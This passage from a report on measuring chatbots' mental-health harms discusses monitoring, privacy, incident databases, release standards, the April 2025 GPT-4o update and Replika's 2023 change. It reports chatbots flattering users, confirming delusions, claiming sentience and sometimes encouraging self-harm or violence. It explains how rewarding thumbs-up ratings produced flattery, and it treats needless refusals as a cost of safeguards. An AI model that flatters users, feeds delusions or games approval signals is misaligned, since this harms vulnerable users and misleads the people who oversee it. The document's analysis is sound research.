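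Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff and reported a severe psychological impact. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He asked for his report to go to the safety or legal team, and got a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, with no better result. This failure was particularly bad because Brooks was reporting how he was doing after the conversations, which is information that logs don't contain.

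Adler also ran OpenAI's safety tools on the transcripts, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, it is unclear whether the company was using such tools on conversations at the time. Either it was using them and nobody seems to have acted on the flags, or it had a way to notice the problem and didn't use it.

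Adler recommends scanning for users at risk, and the Brooks transcripts are a good argument for trying, but they can't show how well scanning would work in general. A tool that flags one disastrous conversation might also flag thousands of people who are writing science fiction or are just excited about an idea. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the tool on ordinary conversations and have someone check the flags.

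### Consent and privacy

To check flagged conversations, reviewers have to read what users wrote, often when those users were in great distress. Manzini and colleagues asked for "appropriate consent" to monitoring after release, but didn't define it. A user may have agreed to let the company improve its models without expecting a stranger to read about their marriage.

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports on leaked documents about people who read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. Some of the prompts contained sensitive personal information. Reviewing conversations can therefore intrude on users' privacy even when the purpose isn't safety.

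One argument against monitoring is that people will stop confiding in an assistant if they think someone may be reading. Some of them have nobody else to tell, and they would lose whatever help the assistant gives. An argument for it is that a person who describes a suicide plan to a company's product may reasonably expect the company to do something about it. Both are good arguments, but they apply to different kinds of monitoring. Passing a named person's messages to a reviewer exposes much more about a user than counting how often an assistant claims to have feelings, which exposes almost nothing. Companies should pass messages to reviewers only in cases of serious danger, and should tell users clearly that this can happen.

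Akpinar and colleagues would go further in protecting users. They recommend testing detectors on artificial or public conversations, so that staff don't have to read real ones routinely, and they warn against using flags to judge individual users. They also want companies to encrypt the results and delete them when they are no longer needed. But a detector's precision and recall depend on the conversations it is used on, as the Replika role-play showed, so a company can't be sure how many flags are right without reading at least some of the real conversations flagged. A reasonable compromise is to ask users for permission to read a small random sample, though those who agree may have less to hide than those who refuse.

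Users' consent to monitoring also doesn't cover the people they talk about, who never agreed to be in the logs. In Anthropic's study, users often asked Claude to judge a partner or relative, and Claude sometimes called that person abusive or narcissistic.

### Access for outside researchers

Almost everything known about ordinary use comes from the companies that sell the assistants. Anthropic has published the instructions it gave its judge model, so another company could run the same study on its own users. Outsiders can use the instructions to check the method but not the results.

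Users can get around this by donating their chats, as Brooks did. Eighteen people also donated the chats used in *DelusionEval*, and approved researchers at other institutions can apply for access to them. Microsoft's team tested its detector on 6,237 replies from that collection. Controlled access lets several studies use the same painful conversations without making them public.

Researchers need to compare chats donated by people who were harmed with chats from people who weren't. Donations leave out anyone who is too ill or embarrassed to share their chats, or who has died.

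Laura Reiley, a journalist whose daughter died by suicide, has urged OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died, as Giacomazzo reported in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. These logs are unusually valuable because researchers would know the outcome. These users can't consent, though, and some would not have wanted anyone, including their families, to read what they wrote. Asking users for permission in advance, much as people register as organ donors, would avoid part of this problem. Researchers would again need a comparison group of similar users who survived.

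The most informative study would follow living users. A company could ask a random sample for permission to combine their logs with a monthly questionnaire about their health, and let an independent team analyse the results. Size is again an obstacle, because by OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, a panel of 10,000 users would include only about 15 who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The company could invite extra people whom its detectors had flagged, and give them less weight in the averages to compensate. Everyone would have to get the same invitation, so that it didn't reveal to anyone that a program had classed them as suicidal.

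## Counting the people who were harmed

Monitoring can count the risky replies an assistant gave but not the people they hurt, and the two numbers can be very different. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of only 19 people. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, so a company counting such replies would find tens of thousands from this small group. The same number could also come from tens of thousands of people harmlessly enjoying a story about a robot.

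### What a case has to show

Blaming an assistant for someone's illness or death takes evidence on four points: exposure, timing, mechanism, and what would have happened otherwise.

For exposure, a chat log can show that the person received the replies in question, if it survives and the family can get it.

Timing means that the replies came before the harm. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. He started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only in the weeks after that. The chatbot might have slowed his recovery, but his heavy use of it can't explain why he became ill.

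A mechanism is a plausible way for a chatbot's replies to lead to harm, such as by repeatedly confirming a delusion. Several mechanisms may operate at once. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors, not the main cause.

The hardest part is working out what would have happened without the assistant. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* notes that patients in earlier decades believed that radio or television was sending them messages. A chatbot may supply the subject of a delusion that the person would have had anyway. But unlike a radio, a chatbot can agree with the person, so it could still strengthen or prolong the delusion.

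Laura Reiley's daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). We can't tell from her chat log whether, without ChatGPT, she would have told one of them and got help, or told nobody.

Comparing groups can answer this question for a population, though not for one person. Suppose that 120 of a million heavy users die by suicide in a year, and that a good comparison group shows that 100 would have died without the assistant. The share of the deaths due to the assistant is

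(120 − 100) / 120 ≈ 17%

Nobody could tell from these figures which 20 people would have lived. The 20 is also a net figure, so if the assistant prevented 10 suicides, it must have contributed to 30 others.

### From database entries to people

Without such a comparison, researchers often start with incident databases, which mostly collect news reports of harm involving AI. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to learn more from these databases. They first define exactly what to count, using a question of the form "Among [subjects] that [have some exposure], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" In their main example, they ask how many conversations in 2024 and in 2025 involved an AI system encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it, when Americans sought support about it.

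A language model searched the AI Incident Database, which relies on reports from volunteers. It found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were about individuals, three described safety tests in which researchers had provoked the bad replies, and three were composite stories about many people or many chatbots. The model still estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events. Nearly all of those events came from two of the composite stories, one of which was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

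The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles automatically. The researchers searched this too and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite stories and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, with four harmful events between them. The two databases probably overlap, so the six cases from the first and the three from this one can't simply be added.

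Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the total from other sources. They estimated that about 34 million Americans used AI chatbots each week in January 2024, and about 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these people talked about suicidal plans in any week, OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT. That gives about 51,000 conversations a week in January 2024 and 365,000 a week in December 2025, with yearly totals of roughly 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

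Next they estimated how many of these conversations went badly. From OpenAI's published test results, they assumed that 60% went badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. This gives about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, an increase by a factor of about 1.7, even though the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%.

The framework labels this combination "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls. After allowing for rough uncertainty in each estimate, the researchers put the probability that this label is correct at only 58.6%.

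The 4 million are conversations, not people. If the same users returned every week, all 12 million of the 2025 conversations could have come from about 365,000 people. A reply that fails to discourage suicide may also leave the user no worse off.

The estimate of 4 million is probably much too high, even as a count of conversations, because OpenAI measured the failure rates on deliberately challenging conversations. The trend is uncertain too. Mengesha and colleagues argue that such errors tend to cancel out when the same method is used in both years, which is reasonable if the error stays the same size. But in OpenAI's study of earlier releases, difficult prompts predicted the direction of large changes only about half the time.

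### Why incident databases give a distorted picture

A harmful event enters a database only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it as relevant. If half of the events reaching each of these six stages passed it, 1/64 of all harmful events, or about 1.6%, would enter the database. If publicity about a lawsuit then led everyone who had recorded a harm to report it, the number of entries would double with no change in the number of people harmed.

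The events that incident databases record aren't typical. Mengesha and colleagues expect them to favour sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking people with the means to be heard. News outlets report a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, but not a user slowly giving up their friends. A few contributors also have a lot of influence. 123 named people had made 84% of the 5,866 submissions the AI Incident Database had received.

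The OECD monitor can count the same event more than once, because it groups articles about an event only if they appear within four days of each other. A news report of a death, a report of the lawsuit months later and a feature article the next year can become three incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues consider the databases a reasonable lower limit on harm, since so much goes unreported. That may be true of harmful events in general, but the databases may not be a lower limit on harm that an assistant caused, because the AI Incident Database accepts "alleged" harm in which an AI system is "implicated", and some allegations may be wrong.

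### Chat logs, health records and lawsuits

Chat logs from people who say they were harmed contain far more detail. Moore and colleagues recruited some of their 19 participants through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. Journalists had confirmed the events in some of the cases. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled every message for 28 features, and its labels matched the researchers' labels (kappa 0.57) about as well as the researchers' labels matched one another (kappa 0.61).

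All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed romantic interest or friendship towards it. After checking the labels by hand, the researchers found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The chatbot encouraged violence in 17% of these cases according to one part of the paper, and in a third according to others. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

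These logs are good evidence of exposure and of the order of events within the conversations. They are weaker evidence of cause because they lack a comparison group, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, but GPT-4o may have flattered contented users just as often. The conversations in *DelusionEval* came from the same logs and also lack a comparison group.

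The search for cases should extend beyond users of companion chatbots. In interviews with nine people who had been through such spirals, more than half had first used a chatbot for practical tasks, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health*.

Health records are useful partly because a clinician has assessed the patient. Moore and colleagues cite a study by Olsen and colleagues, who reviewed a large sample of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. This count misses patients who didn't mention chatbots to a psychiatrist or whose psychiatrist didn't write it down. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that some patients say they use a chatbot but not what they tell it. According to the same review, reports of psychosis appearing or worsening during chatbot use can suggest mechanisms but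 can't establish a cause. The records would at least be comparable if clinicians asked every patient which chatbots they use, how often and for what.

Lawsuits can reveal private records, but the complaints give only one side's account. In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. Other suits concerned Character.AI, the service used by Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, according to a CNN report that Mengesha and colleagues cite. A settlement gives families some redress, but no court decides what caused a death.

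Court decisions wouldn't settle the count either. American civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's product more likely than not contributed to the harm. In the example of the million heavy users, the statistics alone give a 17% chance that the assistant was responsible for a given death, so a family would need more evidence, such as a log in which the assistant encouraged the suicide. Courts could therefore reject most of the claims even though the assistant had caused 20 deaths.

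### What the August 2026 review found

Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) screened 3,137 articles and included 119 in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They drew up a list of 22 kinds of risk and harm from the 32 articles that were purely conceptual. These are things researchers worry about, ranging from suicide and psychosis to weak data security and the sudden shutdown of a service, and a harm's inclusion doesn't mean that anyone has measured it.

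There was the least evidence about the most serious possible harms. Of seven articles on chatbots and psychosis, six were conceptual and the other tested chatbots with simulated users. There were 36 articles on dependence, 19 of them correlational. One study that followed people over time found that poor mental health predicted later problematic use of chatbots, but not the reverse.

Diel and colleagues found "little to no research" on how often failures such as false information and flattery occur in mental health conversations, or on how they affect users. They also said that courts had not ruled on the claims in lawsuits. Their review deliberately left out benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

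Official bodies have reached similar conclusions. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* finds growing evidence of correlation but little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population. A panel described in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* thought that chatbots were probably harming people but that nobody could measure how much.

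### How regulators count the side effects of medicines

Regulators face a similar problem with medicines, because trials before approval are usually too small to reveal rare side effects. They begin with spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in when they suspect a medicine has caused harm. Regulators don't know how many cases go unreported, so they compare proportions. If 5% of the reports about one medicine mention liver failure and 1% of the reports about all others do, the ratio is 5 and the medicine deserves a closer look.

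Researchers could do the same for assistants by comparing the share of reports about each one that mention delusions. But if the share were five times higher for one assistant than for the others, the reason might only be that newspapers had written about delusions and that assistant.

The next step is a comparison group. Suppose that researchers find 200 people with a first episode of psychosis and 200 similar people without one. In the previous three months, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second used an assistant for more than an hour a day. The odds ratio is

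(60 / 140) / (40 / 160) ≈ 1.7

so heavy use is more common among the people who became ill. This still doesn't show that it made them ill. Diel and colleagues cite evidence that people in the early stages of psychosis often search online about their strange experiences, and they may now ask a chatbot instead. Researchers would have to measure use from before the first symptoms, which can be hard to date.

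The most powerful method is linking records. Some countries can connect prescriptions with hospital admissions and deaths for nearly everyone, so researchers can see who took a medicine, when, and what happened next. For AI assistants, this would mean linking company logs with health records, ideally with each user's consent.

Assistants differ from medicines in several ways. Every tablet of a medicine contains the same drug, but two people using the same assistant may get completely different replies, and the company can change the model overnight. Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of dose. The relevant dose is the number of replies of a particular kind that a person received, which can only be counted from the log. Nobody prescribes an assistant, so there is no record outside the company of who uses it, and many people use more than one. As assistants spread, it will also become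 harder to find similar people who don't use them.

Researchers could manage some of these problems if a company gave an update to a random half of its users first. Comparing the two halves would test the effect of the update, but not the effect of using an assistant at all.

AI companies also have weaker duties to report harm than drug makers do. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general models, but nobody has to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a few large developers and incidents such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so developers would probably not have to report one user's suicide.

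### Plans for better data

Several groups want companies to share data on these harms. Moore and colleagues ask them to give independent researchers and health authorities anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases in which nobody was clearly hurt. Borderline cases would be especially useful because they could supply part of the missing comparison group. In JMIR's *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, respondents also asked for figures on how common the harms are and for conversation transcripts with identifying details removed.

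On 19 and 20 October 2026, the AI Psychological Research Coalition, a new group of academics and campaigners, held its first conference at the University of North Carolina. The participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). One is mental illness, including crises and deaths, and another is overreliance and dependency. They also agreed to build shared research infrastructure, coordinate funding, and keep a literature review updated as evidence arrives.

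A shared registry of cases with common definitions could make the numbers much better. Each entry would need the chat log, the dates of the first symptoms and of the heaviest use, other possible causes such as drugs or bereavement, and the reviewers' judgement of what the assistant contributed. Having one entry per person would avoid the duplicates that inflate counts in the news databases.

The coalition calls its literature review "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy", and its backers include groups that campaign against technology companies. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which helped bring the seven suits against OpenAI, had a representative at the conference. Campaigners and lawyers can find cases that nobody else would hear about, but they also have a reason to include doubtful ones, and companies have a reason to leave them out. Clinicians with no stake in the result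 should decide which cases count, using criteria published before they see the logs.

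## Deciding when a model is safe enough to release

Manzini and colleagues ask developers to reduce toxic outputs to a "minimum" before release, but they do not specify whether that means the lowest level that is technically feasible or the highest level that is morally permissible. Developers have to answer this question, at least implicitly, when they decide whether to release a finished model.

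### Two meanings of "minimum"

Developers can easily reduce a model's harmful outputs to zero by having it answer every message with "I can't help with that." The model would never insult anyone or give bad advice, but it would be useless.

Less extreme safeguards involve the same trade-off. For example, a model might write 60 toxic replies in every 100,000 without a filter, and the developer might be able to add one and set it to mild or strict.

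| Setting | Toxic replies that reach users | Harmless replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60 | 0 |
| Mild filter | 10 | 100 |
| Strict filter | 3 | 2,000 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 99,940 |

Moving from the mild filter to the strict one stops seven more toxic replies and blocks 1,900 more harmless ones, or about 270 for each toxic reply. Refusing everything stops the last three, but blocks more than 30,000 additional harmless replies for each one. A developer can measure all these numbers, but choosing a row also requires judging how harmful the toxic replies are. The mild filter is probably enough if they are crude jokes, but stopping one reply that encourages suicide may easily justify 270 needless refusals.

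The highest morally acceptable rate of harm can also be lower than any rate a useful product can achieve. Suppose a company makes a talking toy for five-year-olds as safe as it can, but the toy still describes self-harm to one child in 1,000. The company shouldn't sell the toy, even though it can't lower that rate without making the toy useless.

### Three standards for release

A developer could aim for harm that is as low as feasible. Nobody would have to set an acceptable level of harm, and the standard would get stricter as safeguards improve. But the developer would still have to define "feasible". If the definition ignores the benefits lost to safeguards, the assistant must refuse every request, so someone has to weigh harms against benefits. British workplace safety law does this by requiring employers to reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth,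 though even that standard would allow the toy.

Another standard is that a new model should be no worse than the one it replaces. This is the easiest standard to apply, because the developer has both models and can give them the same prompts. But it doesn't help with a first release, and the old model may have been bad. Declines too small for a test to detect can also add up. If a test can't detect a 10% rise in harmful replies, five updates could each pass while the rate rises by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. And if a new model is less abusive but encourages more dependence, someone still has to decide which matters more.

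The remaining standard is that benefits should outweigh harms, which is roughly how regulators approve medicines. It allows the release of a slightly riskier model if that model gives much better medical advice. The main objection is that nobody has measured the benefits or the harms well, and the company that makes the estimate also profits from the release. A moral objection is that the total benefits can outweigh the total harms even when a few people are very badly hurt.

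### Can benefits to many offset severe harm to a few?

Suppose an assistant saves each of 10 million people 20 hours a year, or 200 million hours in total. Someone who dies with 40 years left to live loses about 350,000 hours. If we simply add up hours, the assistant could cause 570 deaths a year and still do more good than harm. Most people would find that conclusion appalling, because no individual's saved hours matter nearly as much as someone's life.

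But a ban on anything that ever causes a death would rule out cars, peanuts and aspirin. A better reason to allow them is that each person takes a tiny risk for a benefit that is worth it to them. If the assistant causes ten deaths a year and everyone is equally at risk, each user faces a one-in-a-million chance of losing 350,000 hours. That is an average loss of about 20 minutes, which is worth accepting for a gain of 20 hours.

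This justification fails if the risk falls on a particular group. If all ten deaths occur among 10,000 users who are in a suicidal crisis, each of them faces a risk of one in 1,000 and an average loss of 350 hours. The trade-off is still good for nearly everyone else, but it is terrible for these users. Manzini and colleagues presume that a relationship is inappropriate if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits for those involved, so under their test one user's benefits can't make up for another's injuries.

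Benefits are harder to dismiss when they are of the same kind as the harm. If an assistant prevented 30 suicides and contributed to ten, withdrawing it would result in 20 more deaths overall. Some Replika users report fewer suicidal thoughts, according to research cited in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), but such reports can't show how many lives a chatbot has saved. Developers also often have options other than keeping a model as it is or withdrawing it, and may be able to prevent the ten deaths while still preventing the other 30.

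The most defensible rule is to assess whether the benefits outweigh the harms separately for each group known to be at high risk, and then to reduce the remaining harm wherever doing so has few drawbacks. Comparing the model with the previous one is mainly useful for spotting possible problems.

### Testing safeguards in both directions

To protect users, developers can train the model on examples of good replies, then have it write its own and adjust it to favour those that score well. They can also add an output filter, which checks finished replies and can block them. Developers can change this filter without retraining the model. Other safeguards, such as crisis referrals, age limits and break reminders, depend on recognising something about the user or the length of the session. Any of these safeguards can fail to act when needed or act unnecessarily.

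| Safeguard | Failure | Needless intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model helps with a plan for self-harm | It refuses to explain how to kill weeds |
| Output filter | An abusive reply gets through | The filter blocks a helpful reply to someone in distress |
| Crisis referral | A suicidal user gets no hotline number | Someone asking about ADHD gets one |
| Age limit | A child gets the adult version | An adult has to prove their age |
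| Break reminder | Someone in a delusional spiral keeps going | The reminder interrupts a conversation that is calming the user |

Testers need two sets of cases, one in which a safeguard should act and one of harmless cases that look similar. They should report the error rate on each set, because a developer can lower either rate just by making the model more or less cautious.

In the Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment, ChatGPT for Teens gave no crisis referral in 26% of the cases that needed one, but gave an unnecessary one in response to nearly every prompt about ADHD. Making ChatGPT more likely to refer people would have reduced the first error and increased the second. To reduce both, it would have to get better at distinguishing cases that need a referral from cases that don't.

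In *DistressBench*, a filter apparently blocked one model's replies in about a third of the conversations about escalating agitation. A test that counted only toxic outputs would have scored each blocked reply as a success.

Age limits need tests with adults as well as children. The institute's age checks used only supposed 13-year-olds, so they couldn't measure how often the system mistakes adults for teenagers. To test break reminders, a company could show them to a random half of consenting users, then compare how long users in each half stay and how they feel the next day. Counting the reminders shown would not measure whether anyone took a break.

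Combining several safeguards helps less if they share a weakness. A filter that catches 90% of harmful replies in tests would cut them from 60 to 6 per 100,000, but only if it catches the same share of this model's harmful replies. If developers tested it on crude insults, it may miss polite encouragement of a delusion, and the model's training may have missed that too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

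On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon reported that the updated model was absurdly flattering and even supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of the decision to release it.

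Most of the evidence OpenAI collected had favoured the update. It generally scored well on fixed sets of test questions, including those about behaviour. A small number of users had also tried the new model, and they seemed to like it when OpenAI compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide. No test required for release measured flattery, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time.

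Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' vague unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. One change in the update rewarded the model during training for thumbs-up ratings from users, and OpenAI also used such ratings to judge the trial. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well in that trial. OpenAI believes that several changes combined to cause the problem, and that each had looked beneficial on its own.

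OpenAI spent the two days after the release watching early use and feedback. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The flattery was also blatant enough for users to complain about it publicly. Monitoring might take much longer to catch subtler flattery.

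OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws block a release, even when the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement. It also began adding tests for flattery to its release process, and planned to try some models on volunteers first and get their direct feedback, similar to the pilot studies in the 2024 proposal. But volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as other users did, so OpenAI would also need to measure how the model affected them.

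This case is a serious problem for the "no worse than before" standard. The update seemed to meet the standard on nearly everything OpenAI measured, but failed on something OpenAI didn't measure. Restoring the old version didn't make ChatGPT safe either. In May, after the update was withdrawn, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that the world depended on his discoveries.

### When a safeguard causes distress

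Replika's experience in 2023 shows that protecting some users can hurt others. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide. Chatbots that had played a romantic partner now replied "let's change the subject". Replika's founder, quoted in giovanh's *Replika* (2023), said the new filters were necessary to keep the app safe.

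Many users reacted as if a partner had rejected them, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide hotlines. De Freitas and colleagues compared 3,072 posts in Replika forums from before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after. The share containing phrases that suggested mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts).

These counts are small, posts are not diagnoses, and upset people had more reason to post. However, the researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Writers explicitly mentioned mental health struggles in 34 of them, and blamed changes to Replika in 32 of those 34. This makes the link to the change fairly convincing, although the number of people affected is unknown.

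About seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika let people who had joined before February go back to the old version. De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy in an experiment with 320 users of companion apps, who imagined that an update had made their companion cold towards them. On a scale from 0 to 100, their expected grief averaged 51 if they couldn't go back and 39 if they could, compared with 8 for people told of an update that changed nothing. Being able to go back reduced the expected grief, but most of it remained. People may also be bad at predicting how they would feel.

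The authority was concerned about children, but the company removed the feature for adults too. It could have relied on age checks alone, though some children would have passed them. It could also have warned existing users or applied the change to new accounts first. Delaying a change in this way is reasonable when the feature is harmless to the adults who use it, but not when a chatbot is encouraging people to hurt themselves. In either case, developers should test a new safeguard on people who already depend on the product as well as on new accounts.

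### What the law requires

Most of the main rules that apply to assistants in the United States and the European Union require companies to follow procedures or provide information. None explicitly requires a company to measure whether its users' health got better or worse.

| Rule | Main duty | Figures required |
|---|---|---|
| US orders on companion chatbots | Describe existing tests, monitoring and safeguards | Monthly complaints and use, by age group |
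| California's SB 243 | Have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | Yearly number of crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people that they are talking to an AI | None |
| EU Digital Services Act, for ChatGPT | Assess and reduce serious risks | No set measure of harm |

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, issued the American orders in September 2025. They went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI (FTC, 2025).

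The questions in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) closely resemble the 2024 proposal. For each version of a product, a company must state which negative impacts it looked for before release, what thresholds it used, which safeguards it rejected and why, and the job title of whoever approved the release. It must also describe its monitoring after release and any tests of its safeguards, and count the complaints that a minor was harmed. "Negative impact" covers any actual or potential adverse effect, including those from excessive use.

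But the orders only require companies to report what they already know or have done. A company that had never tested for harm could comply by saying so. Miller and Swift (2026) report in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* that the commission issued the orders under a power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, and that it had not yet published its report in June 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the commission separately sent subpoenas to the two companies that October.

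At least seven American states have restricted how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex (2026). California's law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes some general assistants. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish details of it, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

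From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. This number doesn't show whether the referrals helped. A rise could mean that more users were in crisis, that the system had improved, or that it was sending hotline numbers to people who didn't need them. Operators don't have to report how many users they have or how many suicidal users they missed, so nobody could calculate a failure rate.

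An earlier draft of the law would have produced more useful numbers. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. It also required regular independent audits and a published summary of the findings, according to another analysis for the California Assembly. The final law contains none of these requirements.

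The EU's AI Act requires little of ordinary chatbots (Goodwin, 2025). The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI has applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The act's stricter duties cover systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, but not most general assistants. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into other products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A ban on manipulative systems that cause significant harm, or are likely to, has applied since February 2025, but it doesn't require companies to measure that harm.

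The Digital Services Act may matter more. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a class for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). The company got four months to meet extra duties, including assessing and reducing systemic risks (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, 2026). That deadline had not passed as of early December.

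Under the act, these risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Very large services also need yearly independent audits, and approved researchers can request their data. The act comes closer than the other rules to requiring evidence about users, but OpenAI could still try to comply by testing ChatGPT's replies. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission starts supervising the company. If the Commission accepted only evidence about what happened to users, OpenAI would have to start collecting it.
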